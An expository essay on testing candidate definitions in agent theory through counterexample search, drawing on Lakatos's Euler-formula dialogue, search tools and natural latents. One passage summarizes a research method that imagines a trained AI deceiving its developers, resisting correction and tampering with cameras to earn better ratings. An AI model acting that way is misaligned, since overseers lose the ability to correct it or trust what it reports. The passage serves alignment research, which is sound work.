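# Counterexample search as a test of candidate definitions in agent theory

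## How a counterexample can test a definition

Agent theory is a branch of AI alignment research closely related to philosophy and decision theory. Its researchers try to define mathematically what an agent is, what would have happened if it had acted differently, what counts as a cause, and when two systems share a concept. They want these notions to be precise enough to prove theorems about. They begin with a *candidate definition*, a precise formal condition that someone proposes to capture an informal notion (the *intended notion*) but that the field has not yet accepted. Much of the work is finding out whether the candidate definition agrees with the intended notion.

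Software helps with part of this. A *proof assistant*, such as Lean or Isabelle, checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. A *prover* searches for proofs automatically, sometimes using a language model. A *model finder* searches for a small structure that satisfies given formulas. It can therefore be used to look for a *counterexample*, which is a specific object or situation that makes a general claim false or that a definition classifies wrongly.

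All of these programs take the definition as given, so they can check what follows from it but not whether it captures the intended notion. Suppose someone defines a sorting program as a program whose output is always in increasing order. A program that returns an empty list for every input meets this definition, and a proof assistant will accept a correct proof that it does. The definition omits the requirement that the output contain the same items as the input, and checking the proof can't reveal the omission because that requirement appears nowhere in the file.

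The same example suggests how software might help indirectly. A mechanical search would reach the empty list very early, and anyone who saw it would immediately know what the definition lacks.

1. A flawed candidate definition usually has bad consequences that someone can check, such as a contradiction or an absurd instance.
2. Search tools find such consequences faster than people do unaided.
3. People who see the consequence learn from it what the definition should have said.
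4. So the tools help people to form concepts, although they do not choose the concepts.

The word "usually" matters here. A definition may go wrong only on objects too large for anyone to construct, or the intended notion may be too vague to give a verdict, so a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that the definition is right. Whether tools are faster than people is an empirical question, and only a record of cases can settle it. The step that most needs an argument is the one about learning. A counterexample shows that something is wrong and leaves open what to put in its place. (The sorting example makes this look easy, because everybody already knows what sorting is.)

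### Euler's formula and its proof

The best-known account of how mathematicians get from a counterexample to a better definition is *Proofs and Refutations (I)* by the philosopher Imre Lakatos (1963), a dialogue between a teacher and his pupils with the real history in the footnotes. The class has noticed that V − E + F = 2 for every polyhedron it has tried, where V, E and F are the numbers of vertices, edges and faces. A cube, for instance, gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Leonhard Euler noticed the relation in 1750.

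The teacher then offers a proof based on an idea from Augustin-Louis Cauchy in 1811. The teacher imagines the solid as hollow, with a surface of thin rubber, then cuts out one face and stretches the rest flat on the blackboard. This removes one face but no vertices or edges, so the formula holds for the solid exactly when V − E + F = 1 for the flat network. The teacher then draws diagonals across every region that is not already a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so V − E + F stays the same. The teacher then removes the triangles one at a time until only one is left. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or two edges, one vertex and one face, so V − E + F again stays the same. For the last triangle, V − E + F is 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

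Lakatos treats a proof as a way to break a conjecture into smaller claims, or lemmas, that counterexamples can refute, and not as a guarantee of truth. He calls a counterexample *local* if it refutes a lemma and *global* if it refutes the conjecture itself. For example, removing a triangle from the middle of the cube's flat network removes one face but no edge or vertex, so the lemma about removing triangles is false. The cube still satisfies the formula, so this counterexample is local but not global. The proof is faulty, but the conjecture may still be true. The teacher patches the lemma by removing only triangles on the boundary. A pupil then finds an order of removal in which removing the eighth triangle, by then on the boundary, also removes two edges but no vertex and splits the network in two. This leaves the weaker claim that *some* order of removal works.

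Global counterexamples came from outside the proof. Simon Lhuilier published the hollow cube, a cube with a smaller cube-shaped cavity inside it, in 1812–13, soon after Cauchy's proof. He had seen crystals enclosed in other, translucent crystals in a friend's mineral collection. Each of the two cubes contributes 2 to V − E + F, so the total is 4. Lhuilier also described the picture frame, a solid with a tunnel through it, for which the total is 0. Others followed, and the table gives the counts for the main ones.

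| Solid | V | E | F | V − E + F | Step of the proof that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 | none |
| Hollow cube | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 | stretching flat |
| Picture frame | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 | stretching flat |
| Two tetrahedra joined along an edge | 6 | 11 | 8 | 3 | stretching flat |
| Star-polyhedron with star-shaped faces | 12 | 30 | 12 | −6 | stretching flat |
| Cube with a smaller cube sitting on top | 16 | 24 | 11 | 3 | drawing diagonals |
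| Cylinder | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | drawing diagonals |

### Five responses

The simplest response to a counterexample is *surrender*, which means dropping the conjecture because it is false. This is logically sound but wasteful, because the formula holds for a great many solids and the proof helps explain why.

Another pupil, Delta, refuses to accept that the hollow cube is a polyhedron at all. Lakatos calls this *monster-barring*, which means narrowing a definition only to exclude an unwelcome counterexample. The class had been working with "a solid whose surface consists of polygonal faces". Delta now says that a polyhedron is a surface, so that the hollow cube is two polyhedra. Someone produces the joined tetrahedra, and he adds that exactly two polygons must meet at every edge. Then comes the picture frame, and he requires that through every point in space some plane should cut the polyhedron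 in a single polygon. These clauses are not inventions for the classroom. The requirement about planes comes from Ernest de Jonquières, who proposed it in 1890 to get rid of the picture frame, and it also shuts out some dented but tunnel-free solids that have done nothing wrong. An exasperated pupil asks why Delta does not simply define a polyhedron as a system of polygons for which V − E + F = 2. (Richard Baltzer had suggested something close to this in the early 1860s.)

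*Exception-barring* is more honest because it counts the counterexamples as polyhedra and restricts the conjecture instead. One version lists exceptions, such as polyhedra with cavities or tunnels, and keeps the formula for the rest. Lhuilier thought his list was complete, but it lacked the joined tetrahedra, which Johann Hessel noticed only in 1832. A more cautious version restricts the formula to convex polyhedra, where it is safe, but this excludes many dented solids that also satisfy it. Neither version uses the proof to decide which polyhedra to exclude.

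*Monster-adjustment* keeps the object but changes its description. If we count the star-polyhedron's faces as twelve interlocking star-pentagons, V − E + F is −6. If we count the visible triangles instead, it has 32 vertices, 90 edges and 60 faces, so V − E + F is 2. Louis Poinsot counted the star-pentagons in 1809 and concluded that the formula failed. By 1858 he treated all polyhedra as assemblies of triangles and wrote that the formula held for all of them.

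Lakatos recommends *lemma-incorporation*, which means finding the proof step that the counterexample breaks and making it a condition of the theorem. The picture frame breaks the first step because it inflates into a ring, not a ball, and so cannot be stretched flat even with one face removed. We therefore call a polyhedron "simple" if it *can* be stretched flat after losing a face, and claim the formula only for simple polyhedra. This condition also excludes the hollow cube, the joined tetrahedra and the star-polyhedron, though nobody chose it with them in mind. A cube with a smaller cube on top is simple but still gives 3. It breaks the second step, because a single diagonal across the ring-shaped face around the base of the small cube does not cut that face in two. Making this step a condition too restricts the theorem to simple polyhedra in which every diagonal cut divides a face into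 two pieces.

The cylinder is a stranger case. It has three faces (a top, a bottom and a jacket), two circular edges and no vertices, so V − E + F = 1. Yet it meets both conditions. It stretches flat once an end is removed, and every diagonal of its faces trivially divides the face in two, because its faces have no diagonals. This is a *degenerate case*, an extreme or empty instance that satisfies a condition for uninteresting reasons. The repair is to require every face except a triangle to have at least one diagonal, which the proof had assumed but nobody had written down.

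Lakatos calls the concepts that come out of this process proof-generated. A *proof-generated definition* is one whose conditions are those that a proof turned out to need. It need not be a narrower version of the old definition. A globe with countries drawn on it was not a polyhedron in the old sense, but the proof applies to it unchanged, provided that no country or sea forms a ring. The new concept therefore includes such globes but excludes picture frames, and the proof is the reason for having it.

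Counterexamples sometimes turn out to be instances of a more general theorem. Two ordinary solids each have V − E + F = 2, for a total of 4. Gluing them together along one ring of edges removes the two faces in contact. Merging the rings doesn't affect the total, because a ring has as many vertices as edges, so the total falls to 2. Gluing the solids along two separate rings removes four faces, which leaves 0 and produces a picture frame. More generally, V − E + F = 2 − 2(n − 1), where n is 1 for solids that inflate into a ball, 2 for those that inflate into a ring, and so on. Someone who had excluded the picture frame by definition would have had no reason to look for this formula.

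All this supports the premise about learning, but a counterexample teaches the most when there is already a proof, even a bad one, to compare it with. Lakatos has a pupil point out that adding any lemma the cylinder refutes as a condition would technically save the theorem from the cylinder, even "all polyhedra have at least 17 edges". That lemma is ruled out because the proof doesn't use it.

The dialogue may be weak evidence, because it is a tidied history and, according to a footnote, one of its main claims about early geometers is historically false. In *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines*, Martin and Pease (2013) studied mathematicians working together online. In one public problem-solving session with 174 comments, a third of the comments were examples, while only 24% developed the final proof. This fits the view that people use examples to think, but it was a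 single session, and its participants were trying to prove a given statement, not repair a definition. Martin and Pease also think that the method carries over to software, and that programs should perhaps generate concepts and conjectures alongside proofs. Lakatos expected little from machines here. He granted that a suitable program could decide whether an alleged proof is a proof, but thought that no mathematician would be interested in following its method.

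### What a counterexample can hit

Delta and his classmates look at the same nested cubes and disagree about what has gone wrong. There are at least three possibilities.

The fault may lie in the formal wording. A *misstatement* is a formal statement that does not express what its author meant, although the idea may be sound. "Every diagonal cuts the face in two" was meant to describe faces that can be cut into triangles. The cylinder passes because its faces have no diagonals, and in logic a claim about "every" diagonal is true when there are none. Adding one clause fixes the statement without changing the idea behind it. The definition of sorting failed in much the same way.

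The fault may instead lie in a claimed theorem about the definition. Someone who accepts the hollow cube as a polyhedron will keep the definition and conclude that Euler's formula needs another condition.

Alternatively, the definition may not fit the intended notion. Adrien-Marie Legendre's 1794 textbook defined a polyhedron as any solid bounded by plane faces. In the dialogue, a pupil called Pi argues that Legendre meant only the familiar solids, for which the formula was true, and that his definition was accidentally too broad. On this view, Delta kept to the old concept while his critics stretched it, so their counterexamples refuted only a broader conjecture that nobody had made.

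Pi's argument is serious, and Lakatos replies that the stretched concept was more interesting and that mathematics grew by adopting it. The hollow cube alone therefore does not determine what needs revising. That depends on what people hold fixed, so a model finder that printed out the hollow cube would leave the question as open as Lhuilier left it. Another pupil, Kappa, takes the point to its limit by arguing that some object will refute any statement whose terms are read widely enough. Preventing this requires a view about which readings are intended.

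### Four signs of a bad definition

It also helps to separate the ways in which a bad definition can show itself.

- **Inconsistency.** The conditions contradict one another. If they are axioms, every statement follows from them and no proof from them is worth anything. If they are clauses of a definition, nothing satisfies it.
- **Triviality.** A *trivial definition* is one that everything in its domain satisfies, or that nothing does except degenerate cases.
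- **Failure of an expected theorem.** Something that ought to follow from the definition does not, as Euler's formula does not follow from "solid with polygonal faces".
- **Wrong verdicts on cases.** The definition includes an object that is plainly not an instance of the intended notion, or leaves out one that plainly is.

Only wrong verdicts require a person to judge each case, and such judgements have critics, especially in the theory of causation. A program can, without any such judgement, derive a contradiction, show that a condition holds of everything, or produce an object for which a theorem fails, so software is most useful for finding inconsistency, triviality and failed theorems.

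A definition can pass those checks and still be worthless. The earlier proposal to define a polyhedron as a system of polygons for which V − E + F = 2 is consistent, some systems of polygons meet it and others do not, and Euler's theorem follows from it immediately. But it classifies some solids absurdly. A cube with a square tunnel drilled straight through it has 16 vertices, 24 edges and 10 faces, two of them ring-shaped, so it counts as a polyhedron. If four lines are drawn on each ring-shaped face, from the corners of the hole to the corners of the cube, the same solid has 32 edges and 16 faces. V − E + F is then 0, so the solid no longer counts as a polyhedron. A prover would not flag this, but a person would, because being a polyhedron should not depend on a few lines drawn across a flat face.

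Even when a program can do the checking, someone needs a purpose to judge whether the result matters. The expected theorem is one that somebody had a reason to expect. Lakatos remarks that Delta's redefinition of polyhedra as surfaces suits topologists, who are interested in surfaces and not particularly in solids. For them the hollow cube is two surfaces and poses no problem. Someone cataloguing Lhuilier's crystals would find the same definition useless. A trivial definition can also be correct, since a property may truly belong to everything in a domain. An inconsistency may even be the result a researcher hoped for, if the aim was to show that no object can meet every requirement on an attractive list.

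### Definitions that no proof generated

Charlotte Werndl's *Justifying Definitions in Mathematics* (2009) argues that lemma-incorporation, even if it works as described, is an incomplete guide to definitions in general. Lakatos never says exactly what a proof-generated definition is, so Werndl first supplies an account. Use in a proof is not enough, since every definition ends up in some proof. On her reading, a definition is proof-generated if people need it to prove a specific conjecture that they regard as valuable. Uniform convergence is a good example, because the proof that a convergent sequence of continuous functions has a continuous limit requires it. Under pointwise convergence, the more obvious meaning of "convergent", the limit need not be continuous.

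Werndl agrees that proof-generation is a better way to handle counterexamples than monster-barring, exception-barring or monster-adjustment, but she objects that many good definitions are justified in other ways. She studied the notions of randomness in ergodic theory, the mathematics of how systems behave in the long run. She deliberately chose a twentieth-century field because critics had said that counterexamples drove older mathematics but not modern mathematics. She found three further kinds of justification. A definition has *natural-world-justification* if it captures an informal idea that people value for describing or understanding the natural world. Roughly, it has *condition-justification* if it matches an independent condition, and *redundancy-justification* if it removes surplus clauses. A definition can have more than one of these. Weak mixing, a standard notion of randomness,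 appears in her study under both natural-world-justification and condition-justification.

This matters for agent theory, where most candidate definitions aim first at capturing an informal idea, such as agency or causation, and only then at supporting a theorem. A broken proof is less damaging to such a definition than it was in the case of polyhedra, since the definition may capture the idea well and the theorem may have been a bad guess. It is more damaging if the definition classifies a case wrongly, which software cannot assess alone. I think the argument in premises still holds in a narrower form, in which a counterexample to a theorem counts against a definition to the extent that the theorem was part of the reason for adopting it.

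Werndl also separates the reasons for a definition from how someone arrived at it. She imagines a computer that randomly produces a definition that happens to capture an important informal idea. There is a convincing justification for this definition even though nothing guided its formulation. Similarly, when a definition is repaired in response to a machine's counterexample, the origin of the new clause counts neither for nor against it.

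### Looking for the failure first

In alignment theory, Paul Christiano's *My research methodology* (2021) describes the habit of looking for a failure case before looking for a proof. Christiano alternates between proposing a way to train an AI system and trying to tell a plausible story in which the trained system strategically deceives its developers and resists correction. One such story is enough to rule out the proposal, even if he doubts that it would happen in practice. He finds this faster because it is often easier to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to work out how it will behave. He can also use simple or extreme toy cases, because the algorithm is supposed to work in those too.

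In one of his examples, a system predicts what its cameras will show after each possible plan, and people rate the predicted videos. If the system's model of the world is better than the raters', the plan with the best rating may be one that tampers with the cameras. That possibility is enough to make him look for another algorithm. He fills in the details of a proposal only when he can't find a failure story, and the added details usually make one easier to find.

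Christiano uses counterexamples to test algorithms rather than definitions, and his are less precise than a hollow cube. They are stories about the world, which nobody can specify as completely as a computer scientist can specify a graph, so the stories need testing too. One proposal searches for models of the data that a human can understand. As a counterexample, Christiano imagined a system that simulates the world atom by atom. This story was impossible, because the simulation would have to include the computer running it, but a more complicated version avoided the contradiction, so the objection stood. When stories conflict with something he knows, he may write down an assumption about the world and discard every story that violates it. In Lakatos's terms, this is exception-barring if the assumption only serves to remove the stories, and lemma-incorporation if the argument for the algorithm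 also uses it.

Christiano gives the example of cryptography, whose early researchers told stories about how someone might learn something about a secret and only gradually turned them into formal definitions. One such definition, semantic security, roughly requires that an encrypted message give an eavesdropper no usable information about its contents beyond their length.

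## How search tools find counterexamples

For a long time, programmers judged theorem provers by the hard theorems they could prove. A prover given a false statement might run until it ran out of time or memory, but few people considered this a problem. By the early 2000s, people had begun to use provers for small subtasks of large projects, and Ahrendt, Baumgartner and de Nivelle (2004) point out in *Workshop on Disproving* that many of these subtasks have no proof. If a prover gives no answer, its user can't tell whether the statement is false or just difficult to prove.

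Search tools look for counterexamples in at least five ways, which differ in the objects they can find and in what can be concluded if they find nothing. A small invented example shows both differences.

In a simple example, the world has two states, A and B, and an agent can either *stay* where it is or *switch* to the other state. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state, so there are four policies: settle in A (stay in A, switch from B), settle in B (switch from A, stay in B), always stay, and always switch. A reward function gives the agent a number at every step. A reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, set here to 1/2. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher total discounted reward from either starting state.

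Suppose someone proposes that a policy is goal-directed if it is optimal for some reward function. They presumably expect this definition to exclude some policies. For each of the four policies, we can use a tool to try to refute the conjecture that no reward function makes that policy optimal. If all four conjectures are false, the definition is trivial because it excludes none of the policies.

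### Random testing

QuickCheck, a testing tool for the programming language Haskell, starts from a property that should hold for every input. *How to explain a counterexample* (Miller, 2021) gives the example of a sorting program, whose output should be in order and be a permutation of the input. (The faulty definition of sorting left out the second condition.) QuickCheck generates random inputs, checks the property on each, and stops at the first failure. Random failures tend to be messy, so the tool then *shrinks* the input. It tries slightly simpler versions, keeps one that still fails, and repeats until no simpler version fails.

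For the conjecture about always switching, suppose the first random reward function gives 2 for staying in A, 5 for switching from A, −1 for staying in B and 4 for switching from B. Always switching then earns 5 + 4/2 + 5/4 + 4/8 + … = 9⅓ from A and 8⅔ from B, while no other policy earns more than 6 from either state. So the conjecture is false, but it is hard to see why from the four numbers. If each shrinking step replaces one number with 0, always switching remains optimal as the 2, the 5, the −1 and the 4 are replaced in turn. Every reward is then 0, so every policy earns 0 and is therefore optimal, which makes all four conjectures false.

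A reward function that is zero everywhere fits any behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out this degenerate case in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), a paper about inferring a reward function from observed behaviour.

Random testing can reach any input that a generator can build, such as numbers, lists, trees or small programs. If it finds no counterexample, that rules out only the inputs it tried. Tsioka (2026), in *Finding Bugs in Functional Programs using Theorem Provers*, notes that counterexamples can remain hidden if they occur only for rare, very specific or very large inputs. Degenerate cases can be rare in this way. If rewards depend only on the state, always switching is optimal only when both states give exactly the same reward. Two random decimals are almost never equal, while two random whole numbers from −2 to 2 are equal one time in five. Tools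 such as SmallCheck instead test all inputs up to a size limit, so a search that finds nothing rules out counterexamples within that limit.

Random inputs also work poorly when a property applies only under certain conditions. A compiler's specification, for instance, covers only well-formed programs, and a random string of characters is hardly ever one. Chamarthi and Manolios, in *Automated Specification Analysis Using an Interactive Theorem Prover*, call an input *vacuous* if it fails one of the property's hypotheses. A counterexample satisfies the hypotheses but not the conclusion, and a *witness* satisfies both. By default, their tool searches until it has found at least three counterexamples and three witnesses. Witnesses are useful for testing a definition, since a property without any may hold only because nothing satisfies its hypotheses.

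Chamarthi and Manolios reduce the waste by alternating guesses with deduction. Their program, part of a theorem prover called ACL2 Sedan, assigns a value to one variable, and the prover works out the consequences. If these contradict a hypothesis, the program backtracks and tries another value. The order of the variables matters because some can be calculated from others. With the hypotheses y = h(x) and w = h(y), the program should choose x first and then calculate y and w. If it chose y first, it would have to find an x for which h(x) = y. When guessing fails to find a counterexample, the prover splits the property into simpler subgoals and the search starts again on each.

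The tool returns a counterexample, a proof or a summary of what remains open. A single search returns only "fail" when it reaches its backtracking limit, which doesn't show whether the property holds. Chamarthi and Manolios report that the tool found counterexamples in almost all cases where first-year students made mistakes in their programs and specifications, but they give no count.

### Searching every structure of a given size

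The author of the definition might respond to the zero reward by requiring a non-constant reward function. A model finder can test this version.

Model finders such as Nitpick, in the proof assistant Isabelle, turn the search into a satisfiability problem, which is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a list of variables makes a formula true. The tool negates the conjecture, fixes a finite size for the structure, and creates a true-or-false variable for every elementary fact about a structure of that size, such as "element 1 times element 2 is element 3". It rewrites "for all" as a long chain of "and", and "there exists" as a long chain of "or". A standard solver then looks for a solution to the resulting formula, and the tool translates any solution back into a structure. If there is no solution, the tool tries the next size. In the volume by Ahrendt and colleagues,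 Tjark Weber presents such a translation for Isabelle. The formula it produces has a solution exactly when the original statement has a model of the chosen size.

Restricting rewards to 0 or 1 makes the two-state world finite. There are four combinations of state and action, so there are four variables and 16 reward functions, of which 14 are not constant. For the policy of always switching, the solver could return the function that gives 1 for switching in either state and 0 for staying, and for always staying it could return the reverse. Each of the four policies has a reward function that gives 1 for exactly the actions the policy takes, so the definition is still trivial.

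The search is exhaustive within the chosen size, so a result of "no solution" proves that no counterexample of that size exists, but it doesn't rule out larger ones. For example, the model finder Mace can test the conjecture that all groups are Abelian. A group is a set with an associative multiplication, an identity, and an inverse for every element, and it is Abelian if the order of multiplication never matters. Mace finds a non-Abelian group with 6 elements and another with 8. A search that stopped at 5 elements would have found nothing, because every group that small is Abelian.

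Some false claims have only infinite counterexamples, so a search through finite structures could run forever without refuting them. One such claim is that if a function from a set to itself never sends two elements to the same place, it must reach every element. This is true for every finite set but false for the infinite set 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, because adding 1 never sends two numbers to the same place, yet it misses 0.

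### Proving the negation

The model finder has shown only that the revised definition is trivial in one small world, but a short proof covers every world with discounted reward. For any deterministic policy π, we can set the reward to 1 whenever the agent does what π would do and 0 otherwise. Following π then gives a total reward of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), and no policy can do better because no step gives more than 1. The definition is still trivial if the policy must be the *only* optimal one, since any other policy loses reward in a state where it departs from π.

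Provers can search for such refutations automatically. To refute a claim about all inputs, one uses a prover to prove that some input makes the claim false, then reads that input off the proof. Tsioka did this for Haskell programs by translating each program into equations and each property into a claim that a counterexample exists, then running the provers Twee, E and Vampire on them.

One of her examples is a program that prints expressions built from X, Y, addition and multiplication. The property is that two expressions with the same printout are the same expression, apart from the grouping of sums. This is false because the program puts no brackets around a product inside a product, so it prints X × (X × X) and (X × X) × X identically. Like the hollow cube, this counterexample does not settle what should change, since the program could add the brackets or the property could ignore the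 grouping of products too.

The provers are complete, which means that they eventually derive everything that follows from their axioms. So if a counterexample exists and the translation is faithful, they will in principle find it, though it may take longer than anyone would wait. Tsioka found that the provers did extract counterexamples, but more slowly than property-based testing, the family of methods that includes QuickCheck. She attributes the slowness mainly to weak goal direction, meaning that the provers derive many consequences that don't bring them closer to the goal. However, they could refute properties that quantify over functions, which she counts as an advantage over testing.

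A prover that runs out of time doesn't show whether the goal follows from the axioms. But most provers work by assuming the opposite of the goal and looking for a contradiction, and if a complete prover derives everything it can without finding one, then none exists. This rarely happens on hard problems, so Christopher Lynch, in the same volume as Weber, proposes a way to force the prover to finish. Whenever an equation grows too large, his method replaces it with a smaller and more general one that may not follow from the axioms. Because this can strengthen the assumptions, the prover's proofs are no longer reliable. But it is certain to stop, and if the stronger assumptions produce no contradiction, the original ones can't either. The usual shortcut of discarding large formulas has the opposite effect, since proofs stay reliable but failure to find one doesn't show that none exists.

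A refutation can also be hard to learn from, because a proof that a conjecture is false may not give a specific counterexample. Miller imagines a user who still believes the conjecture and keeps trying to prove it, while a machine that has a refutation guides the user to the point where the proof must fail. If the conjecture is about all x, the machine supplies a particular x. If the conjecture has two parts, the refutation may show which one is false, or only that they can't both be true. In the second case, the user should try to prove the easier part first.

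Sometimes the machine produces nothing useful. For example, if the user claims that a path leads from one point of a network to another when no such path exists, the user can only try one route after another. Miller says this project is only getting started.

### Maximizing a violation

The proof above relies on rewarding actions. Suppose the definition instead requires a reward that depends only on the state and differs between the two states. We can check this version by hand. If the reward is 1 in A and 0 in B, the totals are as follows.

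| Policy | Total from A | Total from B | Optimal for some non-constant state reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settle in A | 2 | 1 | yes |
| Settle in B | 1 | 0 | yes, if B pays more |
| Always stay | 2 | 0 | no |
| Always switch | 4/3 | 2/3 | no |

Settling in A is the only policy that is best from both starting states. By symmetry, settling in B is the only optimal policy if the reward is 1 in B and 0 in A. No other cases need checking, because any two different rewards can be turned into 1 and 0 or 0 and 1 by adding the same number to both and multiplying both by a positive number. Adding raises every total equally and multiplying rescales every total, so neither changes which policy is best. Exactly two of the four policies therefore now qualify. The same argument means that a failed search would be a proof even if the model finder tried only the rewards 0 and 1, because those rewards cover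 every case.

Numerical optimization can find counterexamples to claims of the form "this quantity never exceeds that bound". The program starts at a random point and computes the quantity minus the bound. It then moves a little in whichever direction increases this difference, and repeats until no small step increases it further. It does this from many starting points, and any point where the difference is positive is a counterexample. Such a search found a counterexample to a claimed theorem about natural latents, a candidate definition of shared abstraction.

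Someone might claim that, whenever the two states in the two-state world have different rewards, always switching falls short of the best policy by at least 0.01 from at least one starting state. The larger of the shortfalls from the two starting states is two-thirds of the difference between the rewards, so an optimizer would shrink it by moving the rewards closer together. With rewards of 1 and 0.99, the larger shortfall is about 0.0067, which refutes the claim.

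If the search keeps running, it might reach rewards of 1 and 0.999999. A program that treats anything below a millionth as rounding error would then wrongly report that always switching is optimal, so someone has to recheck a numerical counterexample with exact arithmetic or a proof. The near miss is still informative, because requiring a non-constant reward still allows rewards that are almost constant. If the definition also counted *nearly* optimal policies as goal-directed, always switching would qualify again.

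The method can search over objects described by a fixed list of real numbers, such as probability distributions, matrices or rewards on a fixed set of states. If it finds no violation, one may still exist, because there may be no path of small improvements leading to it, or it may need more states than the program used.

The third version of the definition is no longer trivial, but it isn't clearly right. A watchman who walks back and forth between two rooms has a goal, but the definition classifies always switching as not goal-directed. Rewarding the move from one room to the other would capture the watchman's goal, but that brings back action-based rewards, under which all four policies count as goal-directed. The only reason in the example to make rewards depend on states was to exclude some policies, so the change looks a lot like monster-barring.

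### Proposals from a language model

A language model can also propose counterexamples. The user states the conjecture in the language of a proof assistant such as Lean, and the model writes a candidate counterexample with a proof that it refutes the conjecture. If the proof assistant rejects the proof, the model receives the error message and tries again. The model can be unreliable without making the result unreliable, because a counterexample counts only if the proof assistant accepts its proof.

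This method can reach anything that the formal language can describe, including infinite objects and whole families of them. The rule "give reward 1 for whatever action π would take" describes such a family, with one reward function for each policy π. A program that checks reward functions one at a time would never produce this general form. A model's training data may also include the relevant degenerate case, such as Ng and Russell's discussion of the zero reward. How often models succeed is an empirical question.

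When a language model finds no counterexample, the result is harder to interpret than with the other methods. A model finder can check every structure with up to five elements, but nobody can list the objects that a language model has ruled out. The language model may even have come up with the right object but failed to prove that it was a counterexample.

An accepted counterexample also needs review, because the proof assistant checks only the formal statement, which may not match the intended claim. Suppose the file allows the discount factor γ to be 0. Future rewards then have no weight, so all four policies earn the same for any reward on states. The model can refute "always switching is never optimal for a non-constant state reward" by setting γ to 0, and the proof assistant will correctly accept the refutation. The error would be in the formal statement, and the user would fix it by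 requiring γ to be positive.

### Programs that revise the conjecture

These tools all leave a person to decide what to do about the counterexample. Alison Pease set out to automate part of that decision, following Lakatos. She and Simon Colton built the Theorem Modifier (TM), which they describe in the volume by Ahrendt and colleagues. TM takes a false or unproved conjecture and tries to return related statements that it can prove. It combines the prover Otter, the model finder Mace and HR, a machine-learning program that generates concepts. TM handles the conjecture "all groups are Abelian" as follows.

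1. Otter tries to prove the conjecture, and then its negation. If no group at all were Abelian, restricting the conjecture would be pointless.
2. Otter checks whether the conjecture holds only for groups with one element, or only for groups with more than one.
3. Mace looks for groups of each size from 1 to 8 that satisfy the conjecture and groups that violate it, with ten seconds for each search.
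4. HR builds new concepts out of those in the conjecture, for instance by negating a condition or combining two. In one session of 5,000 steps it produced 37 special kinds of group.
5. TM keeps the concepts that apply only to groups satisfying the conjecture, adds each in turn as an extra condition, and asks Otter for a proof.

One of the surviving concepts, which was not specified in TM's input, is the self-inverse group, in which every element is its own inverse. Otter proves that all such groups are Abelian. (In such a group, ab = (ab)⁻¹ = b⁻¹a⁻¹ = ba.)

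One false conjecture about rings, which have both an addition and a multiplication, was that w²xw² = 0 for all elements w and x. Mace found seven rings that satisfied it and six that did not. HR found that in three of the seven, squaring an element always gives the same result as doubling it, and Otter then proved the conjecture for every ring with that property.

Colton and Pease tested TM on 98 non-theorems and report that it found meaningful modifications for 81. For 24 of those, TM showed only that the conjecture was equivalent to having a single element. For another 18, it attached a warning that the new condition might make the conjecture trivially true. The other 39 had no such qualification. The standard library Colton and Pease used contained only nine suitable non-theorems, so they made most of the 98 themselves by altering true theorems, for example by deleting an axiom. TM found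 valid modifications for seven of the nine from the library.

TM reproduces both versions of exception-barring. In 2004 it did not perform lemma-incorporation, which Colton and Pease were still implementing, so it did not use the failed proof to form the new concept. TM chose its concepts because they fitted a few small examples, then checked whether they supported a proof.

Restricting a conjecture can produce an uninteresting theorem. For one conjecture about commutators (expressions of the form xyx⁻¹y⁻¹, which measure how far two elements are from commuting), Mace found four supporting groups and no counterexample. TM restricted the conjecture to self-inverse groups anyway, and Otter proved it. But self-inverse groups are Abelian, so every commutator is the identity and the theorem holds trivially.

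TM could also only add conditions, so it could never have widened "polyhedron" to include a globe with countries drawn on it. To filter out uninformative results, it flags any condition that is equivalent to the conclusion or directly implies it. In the two-state example, always switching is not optimal exactly when the two states have different rewards. A program like TM would therefore flag this condition as a possible restatement of the conclusion, even though the equivalence takes a small argument to prove and whoever proposed the definition would want to know it. Colton and Pease are aware of such cases, which is why TM sets flagged results aside for the user instead of deleting them.

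TM was part of a larger project to model all of Lakatos's methods, including the classroom argument in which he presents them. In her doctoral thesis, *A Computational Model of Lakatos-style Reasoning* (2007), Pease had several copies of HR play students and a teacher. Each student started with its own examples, and the students could dispute whether an awkward object belonged to a concept, as in Lakatos's method of monster-barring.

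Later work moved further towards argument between people. In *Lakatos-style collaborative mathematics through dialectical, structured and abstract argumentation*, Pease, Lawrence and colleagues observe that mathematicians still use computers for little beyond routine applications, and that people often explain this by saying the programs can't do mathematics the way humans do.

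## Natural latents: a search that broke a theorem

Two models of the world can make the same predictions while using very different internal concepts. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made this problem famous, and it comes up whenever someone hopes that a human concept has a counterpart inside an AI system. In *Natural Latents* (2025), John Wentworth and David Lorell look for conditions under which an agent can be sure that its concepts translate.

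In the thought experiment, two agents, Alice and Bob, both observe X₁ and X₂, such as the states of two distant chunks of gas in a container. They agree on how likely every pair of observations is. Each also uses a *latent variable*, an unobserved quantity that explains why the observations are related. Alice's might be the temperature of the gas. She wants her latent to be a function of Bob's, but she knows only that his accounts for everything the two chunks have in common.

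Wentworth and Lorell call a latent Λ *natural* if it meets two conditions.

- **Mediation.** For anyone who knows Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent.
- **Redundancy.** X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone.

Temperature approximately meets both conditions. Either chunk alone is enough to measure it, and someone who knows it learns almost nothing more about one chunk by examining the other.

If Alice's latent is natural, Bob's latent determines it, which is the guarantee she wants. Given any value of Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent. Alice's latent is a function of each of them, so it is independent of itself and must be constant. Conversely, Bob's latent might be a copy of X₁ or a copy of X₂, since conditioning on either copy makes the two observations trivially independent. For the guarantee to hold in both cases, Alice's latent must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone,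 which is the redundancy condition. The two conditions are therefore exactly what the guarantee requires, which is about as good a justification as a candidate definition can have.

### Stochastic and deterministic latents

The redundancy condition above is the *deterministic* version. The weaker *stochastic* version requires only that X₁ gives no information about Λ beyond what X₂ gives, and vice versa, so Λ can contain any amount of irrelevant noise. Suppose Alice tosses a coin in private and takes the temperature together with the result of the toss as her latent. The stochastic conditions still hold because neither chunk of gas carries any information about the coin, but Bob can't work out how it landed.

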